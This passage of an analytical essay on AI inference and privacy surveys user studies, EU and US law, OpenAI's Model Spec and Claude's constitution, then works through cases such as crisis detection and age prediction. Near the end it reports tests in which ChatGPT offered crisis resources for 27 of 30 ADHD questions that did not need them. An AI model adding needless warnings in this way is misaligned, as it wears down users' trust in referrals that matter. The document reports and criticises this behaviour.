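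Participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. The average for "I am comfortable with the system having made this inference about me" was 3.97. When asked afterwards about their feelings, participants averaged 4.33 for "interested" and 1.72 for "afraid". Still, 14 of the 18 participants gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2. The ratings may also be higher than they would be for a commercial profile, because participants were reading a private report that even the researchers didn't collect.

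Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It was 4.82 for the 82 that they rated lowest on both. The link with intrusiveness is not very informative, because participants rated whether an inference felt like "a violation of my personal boundaries", which is close to asking whether it made them uncomfortable. The link with surprise is more informative. Inferences that were intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17, well above 1.74, although there were only 12 of them. One woman who read that she might be socially isolated said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't expected that the system could reach it from what she had typed.

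### Wrong about me, or none of its business

Some inferences made people uncomfortable because they were wrong. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the software assumed a detail in it was true of the participant. Another had asked for something once and found it recorded as a habit. A third participant's brainstorming about acting was for a business class, but the software inferred an interest in acting.

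Other inferences were accurate, but people didn't want the system to have that information. One participant felt violated by an inference about legal records and gender identity, given the political climate. Another didn't want to reveal unpublished research. People also rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not worthwhile for the system to have. For example, someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

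Inaccurate inferences were much more likely to cause discomfort. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 accurate inferences (9%) and 22 of the 34 inaccurate ones (about 65%, assuming that "inaccurate" means an accuracy rating of 1 or 2).

People wanted to correct false conclusions, but some were happy for the system to keep a true one as long as nobody else could use it. Some also wanted conclusions to expire when the task was over.

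### Who may use a conclusion

Participants also rated their comfort with three uses of each inference. The table gives the averages for all inferences and for the categories people were most and least willing to share.

| Inferences | AI platform, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target ads | Outside services, to take actions for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
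| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Even the nine participants who were most concerned about privacy gave the platform an average rating of 3.56. People explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the others. If they thought an inference was useful for the system to know, they were more comfortable with the platform using it, but no more comfortable with advertisers using it. The rating for outside services is harder to interpret because about half the participants found the idea too abstract to tell apart from advertising.

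These questions paired each recipient with a single purpose, so the answers can't show whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. Scenario surveys can separate the two by varying several details of an information flow independently. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2025), a set of lecture slides, gives a template for such questions based on the theory's five parameters. One question it produces is whether a professor may tell the head of department about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. Researchers can estimate how much each detail matters by asking many people about many combinations.

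*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 300 American ChatGPT users. Each rated 30 scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with an organisation. The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings did not detectably differ by recipient (a hospital, an insurance company or a big technology company) or by purpose (advertising or research). They fell by about four points if nobody had told the user about the collection, and by about two if the conversations still contained identifying details.

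This can be reconciled with the gap between the platform and advertisers if people mainly distinguish the company they are talking to from everyone else. The recipients in these scenarios were all organisations with which someone had shared the conversations, and Monteiro and colleagues' participants also distinguished little between outsiders, giving advertisers and outside services the same rating for 137 of the 215 inferences. Tran and colleagues' participants were also fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers (62.9 out of 100), but not their email (16.6).

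### When the scenario names the inference

An earlier survey, *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020), tested how people respond when they learn what a recipient will infer. About 1,400 members of a panel chosen to represent the US population each rated 30 scenarios about location tracking on a slider from "Definitely Not OK" (−100) to "Definitely OK" (+100).

The survey had three versions, each with different respondents. In the basic version, an employer might use data from a mapping app to find out whether a person was at a liquor store. The average rating was −28.7. The next version added how long the tracking lasted, and the average fell to −36.0. The last version also named a conclusion, such as whether the person had a drinking problem, and the average fell to −46.2.

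People objected more to longer tracking when the scenario didn't name a conclusion drawn from it, but duration had no statistically significant effect when it did. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that people who object to long surveillance are objecting to what it lets others infer. This is plausible, but a drinking problem is also a vivid detail that could have distracted people from the rest of the scenario.

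Naming the conclusion lowered scores most for recipients people had been willing to trust. Scenarios with the FBI averaged about 0 in the basic version, −11 with the duration and −36 with the conclusion. Scenarios with a commercial service such as Yelp stayed at about −47 in all three versions. Someone who accepts that the FBI may know where people are doesn't necessarily accept everything the FBI could infer from it. This supports Nissenbaum's claim that a conclusion needs its own norms, separate from those for the data behind it.

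Tran and colleagues' results support that claim less. Their participants rated sharing conversations to assess mental health no worse than sharing them to improve the user's experience. Perhaps people find a general purpose less alarming than a specific conclusion about a person, or perhaps they stopped reading closely when seven details changed from one scenario to the next.

### How well people foresee inferences

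If surprise is part of what makes an inference uncomfortable, it matters how well people can predict what a model will infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short invented online comments. A language model could infer one of eight attributes from each comment, such as the writer's age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute.

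Participants recognised the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Even this may exaggerate their skill, because someone who answered "likely" to everything would have scored 100%. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. People who used chatbots often did no better than those who rarely used them.

The researchers then told participants which attribute the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% when ChatGPT did the rewriting. One commenter wrote that people respected him more for driving them around since he turned 30, and the model inferred that he was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which left the clue in place. Rewording like this was the most common strategy and the least successful. Replacing a specific detail with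 a more general one, or making the comment ambiguous, worked better.

People may be better at spotting clues in their own messages than in a stranger's. But these participants knew that every comment revealed something, whereas Alice had no such warning when she typed that she had a fever "again". Asking users to protect themselves by choosing their words carefully is therefore unlikely to work.

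### Which theory fits the answers

The theories are about what privacy is or what people owe each other, so a survey can't refute them. But each suggests what people who care about privacy should mind.

Monteiro and colleagues found that false conclusions caused more discomfort than true ones. Most access theorists would expect the reverse, because they hold that nobody loses privacy through a false belief. They can answer that people dislike false beliefs for reasons other than privacy, which is surely right about the participant whom the software gave the wrong name. The theory also fits people's reluctance to let advertisers learn more about them, but it doesn't explain why they minded so little that the platform already knew.

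The effect of surprise fits Andrei Marmor's version of the control theory, in which people need to know roughly what their actions reveal. The interest in self-presentation that Marmor describes also covers false conclusions. But participants hadn't chosen to reveal most of what the software inferred, and they were still comfortable with most of it. Tran and colleagues' results are also awkward for control theorists, because telling people about the collection was about as acceptable as asking for their consent, even though only asking gives them a choice.

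Contextual integrity best explains Monteiro and colleagues' results. It explains why usefulness made an inference more acceptable when the platform held it but not when an advertiser did, and why someone who used ChatGPT for work objected to conclusions about family. The results support the theory less than they seem to, because the researchers used it to design their software and interpret the answers. The theory also implies that the recipient and the type of information should matter, but Tran and colleagues detected no effect of either on their participants' answers. Nissenbaum could reply that norms for chatbots are still forming, but she could say the same whatever the surveys found.

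### People nobody asked

Monteiro and colleagues' sample was small, young and unusually familiar with AI. A larger study by Radway, Robert and colleagues, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), had 465 adults install an app that drew conclusions from their calendars, contacts, location and up to ten photos. Participants rated 49% of the conclusions accurate and another 17% somewhat accurate. All participants in these studies lived in the US, and norms may differ elsewhere. Nissenbaum's slides give the example of whether universities should tell parents how their adult children are doing.

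Phones also contain a lot of information about other people. Nearly a quarter of the conclusions in Radway and colleagues' study were about "you or someone close to you". One was that the participant or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. The participant confirmed this, but nobody asked the child's family whether they minded the inference.

Users can't simply answer for other people. In a pilot for the location survey, people gave tracking an average rating of −35 when the scenario said "you" and −27 when it said "a person", so they were somewhat more tolerant when the subject was someone else. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were relatively protective of conclusions about their relationships, but they were reporting their own discomfort, not that of their partners or relatives.

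People can also accept a practice that is wrong, which is why Nissenbaum requires norms to be legitimate as well as established. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants was comfortable with the platform's inferences because of having "consented and signed away that violation" in exchange for help with emails. The participant still called it a violation, so the comfort rating may partly reflect resignation. Discomfort is also an unreliable test of whether an inference is wrong, since Alice's manager would probably be very uncomfortable with the conclusion that he bullies his staff.

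## What the law and AI developers' own rules say about inferred facts

In August 2022, the EU's highest court ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing the name of a public official's partner on the internet falls under the EU's rules for sensitive data. The name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can often work out from it whether the official is gay. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the country's ethics commission to publish information about public officials' private interests, including their partners' names. It reached the court after an official objected, according to Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Recognizes Inferred Special Categories*.

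Those rules are in Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article forbids organisations to process data revealing a person's health, religion, political views or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* quotes the Court as including in this category any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information concerning a natural person". According to Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, people could therefore oppose the online publication of details from which others can infer sensitive facts, if publishing them isn't strictly necessary. By the same reasoning, Paula's assistant was handling health data when it asked a conference hotel for somewhere to store insulin, even though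 it never mentioned diabetes.

The Court has since gone further. A 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority concerned Meta's records of Facebook users' visits to other websites, including some on sensitive subjects. The Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information a visit reveals is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In the Lindenapotheke case of 2024, it held that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines on Amazon are health data, even though a customer may be buying for someone else.

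These rulings protect people from true conclusions and also from false ones, which are hard to cover under access theories of privacy. A retailer that inferred pregnancy from purchases would owe the same care to the shoppers it was wrong about, and couldn't defend itself by saying it hadn't meant to find out.

On the same day as the Lindenapotheke ruling, the Court decided a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned being gay at a public panel discussion. It held that his remark did not entitle Meta to gather other data about his orientation from outside its platform and use them to target advertising at him. Making a fact public therefore doesn't allow companies to deduce it from other sources.

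Solove's objection that protecting every revealing clue makes nearly all data sensitive applies to these rulings. The Court has not set a probability below which a clue no longer counts as sensitive data, and in the Meta case it left the national court to decide whether particular visits revealed anything sensitive. Users' remarks about food can hint at their religion, so a literal reading of the rulings would bring a large share of an assistant's conversations under Article 9.

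A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would have limited special protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published in November 2025, but the proposal would add an exception for sensitive data that end up in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. A developer who found such data would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the system from using them in its outputs or disclosing them. This requirement suits stored records better than inferences, because a developer can't remove a conclusion that the model draws anew from each message.

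### Inferences that the AI Act bans

The GDPR usually lets people consent to sensitive inferences, but the EU's AI Act bans some even with the subject's consent. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation, but this ban does not cover sorting by health.

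The ban on inferring emotions depends on the setting, broadly in line with contextual integrity. Legislators were concerned about the power employers and schools have over the people they monitor, and doubted that software can read emotions reliably. A call centre may not use AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, but the ban does not stop it from analysing customers' voices in the same way.

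The Commission's guidelines interpret the emotion ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. The ban would apply if Alice dictated her email and her employer's software detected fear in her voice, but not if the software inferred the same fear from the words of a typed apology. The guidelines count the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric, but not what they type. This distinction makes little sense if the aim is to protect employees from having their feelings inferred, since the employer learns the same thing either way.

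### The right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that EU law gave people too little protection from conclusions drawn about them. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice had held that an immigration service's legal analysis of a residence application was not the applicant's personal data. In 2017, it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data, but that the candidate couldn't use the right to correct data to change wrong answers. So people might be able to see an assessment of themselves but not contest it.

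Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right against "high-risk inferences", meaning conclusions that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used to make important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the conclusion is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge the conclusion afterwards.

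An assistant could meet these conditions if it considers pregnancy before answering a question about isotretinoin from a user who mentions a missed period. The missed period is an obvious reason to consider pregnancy, and the evidence only has to be good enough to justify a warning. An insurer that searched users' emails for signs of chronic illness would probably fail the first condition, however accurate its predictions were. The proposal requires more than statistical quality, and its conditions about data and purpose resemble contextual integrity.

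The EU has not enacted this right, but courts and legislators have adopted parts of it. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions can then apply to the agency as well as the lender. In another case, a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held in 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from basing their assessment of whether someone can repay a loan on Article 9 data or information from social networks.

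These protections mostly cover credit and other decisions with serious effects. If an assistant concludes that Alice is ill and suggests less demanding jobs, it probably hasn't made a decision in this legal sense, because she still chooses where to apply.

### Two American approaches

California's privacy law gives people a right to know what personal information a business holds about them. In March 2022, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded in a formal opinion that this right covers inferences the business has drawn itself, even from public records. A business may keep its methods secret if they are trade secrets, but it must disclose the inferences.

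The opinion applies only to inferences that a business uses to create a profile of someone, so it doesn't cover, for example, working out a customer's full postal code to make a delivery. California's right to delete is also limited to information that a business collected from the consumer. Alice could find out that a company has recorded a possible chronic illness and ask it to correct the record if it is wrong, but she has no clear right to have a true conclusion deleted. On a control theory of privacy, she therefore lacks much of what would make seeing the conclusion useful.

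Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, applies as soon as a company infers health data, because its definition of "collect" includes inferring. It covers health data derived from other information, including by machine learning. A company needs a person's consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide something the person has requested. An assistant could infer that Alice is unwell in order to write her sick-leave email, but it would need her consent to infer that she has a chronic illness if the email didn't require it. The company would need a separate signed authorisation to sell what it inferred.

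This comes close to letting the request determine which inferences are acceptable. But the act doesn't protect people acting as employees, so it wouldn't stop Alice's employer from using the same email to assess her health.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 prohibited models from giving out people's private or sensitive details, even when anyone could find them on the web. This was a "root" rule, which neither users nor developers can override. The rule allowed for context, so a model could give out the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not the mayor's personal number.

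The rule concerned what a model tells users, and most of OpenAI's examples involved facts that someone could look up. In one example closer to inference, a user asks for the contact and financial details of everyone who works at a company called Acme. In a reply that OpenAI gives as a violation, the model plans to collect employees' names, guess their email addresses from patterns such as first.last@acme.com, and send test messages to see which ones bounce. This suggests that inferring a private fact can break the rule, just as looking it up can. But in the same reply the model also proposes searching for home addresses and credit card numbers, so it's unclear from this example whether a model may guess, say, why a colleague has stopped drinking.

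Another part of the 2025 version made that case harder. OpenAI wanted models to transform or analyse material that users supplied, assuming that the users had permission to share it, such as by turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. This exception covered classifying text, but models weren't supposed to add disallowed content or infer missing parts of it. If a user pasted in a colleague's messages and asked whether she was pregnant, answering could count as either permitted classification or prohibited inference.

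OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, which requires them to infer more about users. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and finds that OpenAI now emphasises preventing the exposure of private personal information more when it explains what root rules are for.

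A new subsection explains how models should use memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI asks models to respect "contextual integrity", because information that suits a private answer may be out of place in an email or a shared document. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. The 2025 privacy rule dealt with users who ask about other people, while the new guidance also protects the user when the assistant writes to someone else, as in Paula's case.

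The guidance also applies before a model writes to anyone. KIberblick reports that models should distinguish what a user said from what the models inferred, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. They should not use or mention context "merely because it is available", but should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, misinterpreted or wrong for the audience. If something is unclear or sensitive, they should state their assumption or ask. These practices could prevent some mistakes people have found in profiles of themselves, such as a one-time request recorded as a habit.

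OpenAI also gives users some control. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority, and if a user asks how context affected an answer, the model should reply completely and accurately. But Mowshowitz notes that models should use the context silently or naturally when possible. This makes conversations less awkward, but a user can't correct a conclusion she never hears about, and she may have no reason to ask.

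According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the Spec's new values is "care", which includes following relevant social and professional norms. This also resembles contextual integrity and shares the weakness that the norms may be bad, as in a town where neighbours freely speculate about who is gay.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, so they don't teach models what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example has this problem, because the user disclosed the pregnancy herself and her colleagues clearly shouldn't learn of it from a draft. The case would be harder if the model had inferred the pregnancy from her questions about food, or if she wanted to ask her colleagues to cover a series of morning appointments, since the request itself might let them guess. Even clear guidance doesn't guarantee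 compliance. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the Spec only 87% of the time overall.

### OpenAI's privacy policy

Unlike the Model Spec, which covers models' behaviour, a privacy policy covers what the company does with people's data. In its 2025 privacy policy for US users, OpenAI said that it does not process sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about a consumer. The wording follows California's privacy law, which lets people limit how a business uses their sensitive information but exempts information that the business doesn't use to infer characteristics about them.

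Taken literally, the statement restricts inferences from sensitive data, but not inferences about sensitive facts from other data. The promise would cover using a stated pregnancy to infer that someone is likely to move house, but it would not stop a company from predicting pregnancy from purchases of unscented lotion, which few people consider sensitive data.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

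*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. Claude should weigh privacy along with other values, such as access to information, when deciding whether to help. The constitution is firmer about businesses that build products on Claude. Whatever they instruct, Claude should refuse to help them act illegally against users, including through unauthorised data collection or privacy violations. The constitution also warns Claude against unfounded assumptions about a user's age, but it has no general rule about inferring sensitive facts.

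Judgement is useful here because the same inference can be helpful or intrusive. A model that weighs the circumstances could help a user work out whether a friend's messages suggest a risk of suicide, but decline to speculate about the friend's sexuality. But the friend cannot predict what Claude will conclude about them. Askell and Carlsmith accept that judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate, and they favour firm rules where not having them would encourage manipulation. Questions about third parties seem to be such a case, since someone who wants to pry can easily claim to be worried.

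### Where the rules leave gaps

The table shows which stages of an inference each rule mainly governs and which theory of privacy it most resembles.

| Rule | Main stages | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | All five | Control, through consent; contextual integrity, through exceptions for settings such as healthcare |
| AI Act, emotions at work and in education | Drawing | Contextual integrity |
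| AI Act, biometric sorting | Drawing | Access, because consent makes no difference |
| Right to reasonable inferences (proposed) | Drawing and acting | Contextual integrity, with some control through challenges |
| California's right to know | Keeping | Control |
| Washington's health data act | Drawing, keeping and passing on | Control, with an exception for what the request needs |
| Model Spec 2025, privacy rule | Stating | Access, adjusted for context |
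| Model Spec 2026, guidance on context | Keeping, stating, acting and passing on | Contextual integrity, with some control |
| OpenAI's privacy policy | Drawing | Contextual integrity, as a limit on purpose |
| Claude's constitution | None in particular | None in particular |

None of these rules clearly covers a user who asks an assistant why a colleague has stopped drinking. The GDPR doesn't apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household reasons, so the user probably breaks no data protection law by asking from home. The company that runs the assistant can't rely on that exemption for its own processing, but it can't realistically ask the colleague for consent before each answer. The American laws also give the colleague no say over the conversation. The developer's instructions to the model are therefore the colleague's main protection, and neither the 2025 Spec nor Claude's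 constitution settles whether a guess counts as private information.

The rules also do little about a conclusion that an assistant draws, uses and discards within a single reply. The GDPR can apply to it, but by the time Alice asks to see her data, there may be nothing left to show her. California's right to know doesn't help because the assistant hasn't added the conclusion to a profile. Under the 2026 Spec, she could ask whether something she said about her health affected which jobs the assistant suggested, and it should answer truthfully, but she would only think to ask if she suspected that it had left some jobs out.

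## Which theory should guide an assistant: cases and a procedure

Control theories, access theories and contextual integrity all give an assistant a reason not to tell a user that a colleague who has stopped drinking may be pregnant. They lead to the same verdict on many other requests, so choosing between them depends on the cases where their verdicts differ.

Comparing the theories requires a definite version of each. The most suitable control theory is Menges's source control, and the most suitable access theory covers both stored conclusions and people's beliefs.

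### Conclusions about the user

A man asks for a week of dinner recipes and mentions that his doctor has told him to eat less potassium. Doctors often give this advice to people with kidney disease, so the assistant suspects he has it and keeps the salt low as well. All three theories permit this inference because it serves his request and nobody else learns of it.

The theories differ if the assistant saves the conclusion to the user's profile. An access theorist who counts stored conclusions thinks the user then loses privacy, and a control theorist thinks the assistant should ask him first. Under contextual integrity, using the note may be proper for planning his meals but improper for his job application. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this kind of reuse contextual migration. It recommends that systems keep and enforce limits on where they may use a fact, instead of retrieving whatever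 is semantically relevant to a request. Relevance alone is a poor test because an illness can be highly relevant to an application for a physically demanding job.

Some users ask an assistant what it can tell about them. The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026) encourages readers to try this and warns that the answers can be unsettling. Control theories give the strongest reason to answer fully, because people can't correct or delete a conclusion they haven't seen. On the access view, nobody loses privacy as long as only the user reads the reply. But a jealous partner who picks up the user's unlocked phone can ask the same question and learn in a minute what would otherwise take hours of reading.

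The question is also hard to answer truthfully, because a model can generate new guesses on the spot, and a list that mixes these with stored notes would mislead the user about what the company holds. A good answer separates what the user said, what the system had already concluded and what the assistant is guessing now. Some conclusions also need a warning. If months of increasingly confused messages suggest dementia, a user who asked out of curiosity may not want to find that in a list of her interests. The assistant can tell her that one of its impressions concerns her health and ask whether she wants to hear it.

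### Conclusions about other people

Suppose a user asks whether a named colleague is gay or pregnant. The colleague would probably want to share that news personally, would lose privacy if the guess were right, and works in a setting where people make such announcements themselves. The assistant should decline to guess, even if the user has a kind motive. A manager who wants to offer a pregnant employee lighter duties can tell the whole team how to request them, without knowing who is pregnant.

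Photographs are harder because an assistant usually can't tell who took them. A user who asks which beach appears in her own holiday photo learns only where she once was, and none of the three theories counts against answering. If the picture shows a stranger's kitchen with a street outside the window, the user learns where that person lives, and all three theories count against answering. Anyone can claim that a photograph is their own, but the assistant can still treat the two pictures differently because people rarely need help locating their own home. An honest user loses little if the assistant declines to locate the kitchen, but a stalker would gain a lot from an answer.

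An employer asks an assistant which of its 40 engineers are likely to resign or fall ill. The source control view counts against both predictions, because the engineers would hardly want their employer to have that information. On the access view, each engineer whom the assistant correctly identifies loses some privacy. On most versions of that view, an engineer whom the assistant wrongly expects to resign loses none, although she may miss a promotion because of the prediction and then resign as a result.

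Under contextual integrity, the two requests differ. Employers have long planned for resignations, and if this one learns that engineers with below-average pay tend to leave, it can raise their pay without needing a list of names. News of an illness normally comes from the employee, who can decide how much to explain. The assistant can therefore estimate how many engineers will leave and suggest why, but should not predict who will fall ill. Even a group estimate can reveal too much. In a team of three, a forecast that two will leave comes close to naming them.

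In another case, a woman pastes in messages from a friend who asks her boyfriend's permission to go out and says that he checks her phone. The woman asks whether this suggests abuse. The boyfriend would certainly prefer that nobody draw that conclusion, the friend might feel exposed by it, and both lose some privacy if it is true. But friends commonly seek advice when they are worried about each other, and this woman already has the messages. The assistant should explain that such behaviour is a warning sign, but that one side of a conversation can't establish everything the boyfriend has done. It should also explain how to raise the subject safely. If the user instead asks whether the messages suggest that the friend is planning to leave her boyfriend, the assistant should decline, since the user may be the boyfriend.

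Finally, a reporter asks whether a politician's slurred speech in a video means that he is ill. The politician would probably refuse to discuss it, and he loses privacy if the assistant's guess is right. But voters have a legitimate interest in whether he can do his job, and much less in an illness that doesn't affect it. A short video is also weak evidence for a diagnosis, as Instagram photographs are for depression. The assistant can collect what the politician's office has said, explain what a video can't establish and suggest questions to ask, without offering a diagnosis.

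| Case | Source control | Access | Contextual integrity | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring recipes to an illness the user never named | Permits it, but ask before saving the conclusion | No loss unless the software stores it | Permits it for cooking | Adjust the recipes and don't save the illness |
| User asks what the assistant can tell about them | Favours a full answer | No loss if only the user reads it | Permits it | Answer, and separate guesses from records |
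| Is a named colleague gay or pregnant? | Forbids guessing | Loss if the guess is right | Forbids guessing, if the norms are legitimate | Decline, however strong the signs |
| Where did I take this holiday photo? | Permits it | No loss | Permits it | Name the place |
| Where is this stranger's home? | Forbids it | Serious loss | Forbids it | Decline |
| Which staff will resign? | Counts against it | Loss for those correctly identified | Permits planning, but planning rarely needs names | Give causes and an estimate for the group |
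| Which staff will fall ill? | Counts against it | Loss for those correctly identified | Forbids it | Decline |
| Do a friend's messages suggest abuse? | Unclear, because the two subjects' wishes may conflict | Some loss for both if true | Permits it between friends | Explain the warning signs and how to help |
| Is this politician ill? | Counts against it, unless the public's need outweighs his wishes | Loss if the guess is right | Permits what bears on the office, given good evidence | Help with the public record but don't diagnose |

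### When failing to infer is the mistake

A man who has just lost his job asks how soon a new life insurance policy pays out, and then who would take in an elderly dog. Together, the questions are a reason to worry about suicide, though neither mentions it. An assistant that treated them as ordinary questions would fail him, even though suicidal intent is among the most private facts anyone could infer.

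More than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, including indirect cues. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so these people are roughly one in a thousand. Suppose a detector recognised 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 900,000 people correctly and 10 million wrongly, so about one flag in twelve would be right. A flag like that is reliable enough to justify a gentle question, but far too inaccurate to justify telephoning someone's family.

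OpenAI's alerts for adults therefore combine detection with user choice and human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an option for users over 18 to name someone ChatGPT may notify. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* reports that trained staff review each case first, and that the contact learns the user has discussed suicide but receives no transcript. OpenAI concedes that an alert may not always reflect what the person is experiencing. The user chooses the recipient in advance, whereas Samaritans Radar let any follower sign up for alerts.

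This is what a control theorist would want, but it doesn't help people who never set it up, and NPR notes that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. Menges's theory could support an alert against a user's present wishes, because it protects her stable desires, which may include staying alive. But an assistant that claims to know someone's deep self better than she does could justify almost any intrusion. Contextual integrity gives a narrower justification for an alert. In many settings, norms allow people to break a confidence to prevent a death, but only by telling someone who can help, so they don't support telling an employer or an insurer.

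Recognising a crisis helps only if the system responds. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. They explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts begin only about three hours after a parent links the accounts, but the institute says it had linked some of them for longer.

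ChatGPT also erred in the other direction. It offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 ADHD questions that the institute's clinicians thought didn't need them. The testers worried that teenagers who often see needless referrals will stop reading them.

Before OpenAI launched its teen version, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to serious crisis messages contained a question. Afterwards, only 13% did, although a change in the underlying model could also explain the drop. Asking whether someone is safe right now is valuable because it takes little effort and lets them correct a false alarm.

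### Estimating whether a user is a child

OpenAI began predicting ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day they use it, their patterns of use and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics they discuss as another signal. The prediction can override a date of birth the user supplied. When OpenAI isn't confident of someone's age, it defaults to the safer experience.

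According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), since August anyone OpenAI estimates to be under 18 automatically gets a version of ChatGPT with extra protections. These include limits on graphic violence, sexual role play and content that encourages unhealthy dieting. OpenAI also says it won't show ads to these accounts. Users can see their age category in the settings. Adults misjudged as under 18 can prove their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to a company called Persona, which deletes it within seven days and doesn't pass it to OpenAI.

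Users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can also use Persona, if their account offers that option. This is a poor kind of control, because they can avoid the inference only by disclosing more. *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox* (Daly, 2026) similarly criticizes a US Senate bill that would require AI companies to adopt special privacy rules for children, because companies would have to collect more data to comply.

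The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT's age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have got stuck in the teen version. If ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and the system misjudged 5% of them, it would move 45 million adults to the teen version along with the 88 million minors it recognised, so about a third of the people moved would be adults. Lowering the threshold to catch more minors would move even more adults.

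In August, the Youth AI Safety Institute wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders didn't know how well OpenAI detected teenagers who gave a false age. Its testers then used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 messages over seven days about subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A week may be too short for a system that relies on long-term patterns, but that doesn't excuse ignoring a user who states her age, since no inference is needed.

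In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) draws on the same tests and argues that OpenAI must either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks. Users would lose some privacy either way, because faster identification means inferring more about them and stronger checks mean they have to disclose more.

Some inference about age is still defensible. Shop assistants routinely guess whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol, and few people mind, because the guess is rough, serves one purpose and leaves no record. A similar norm would let ChatGPT estimate whether a user is under 18 in order to protect her, but not work out her exact age or use the estimate to help advertisers. Source control handles this case less well, because a 12-year-old who doesn't want ChatGPT to notice her age is one of the users it should protect.

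### Why contextual integrity should lead

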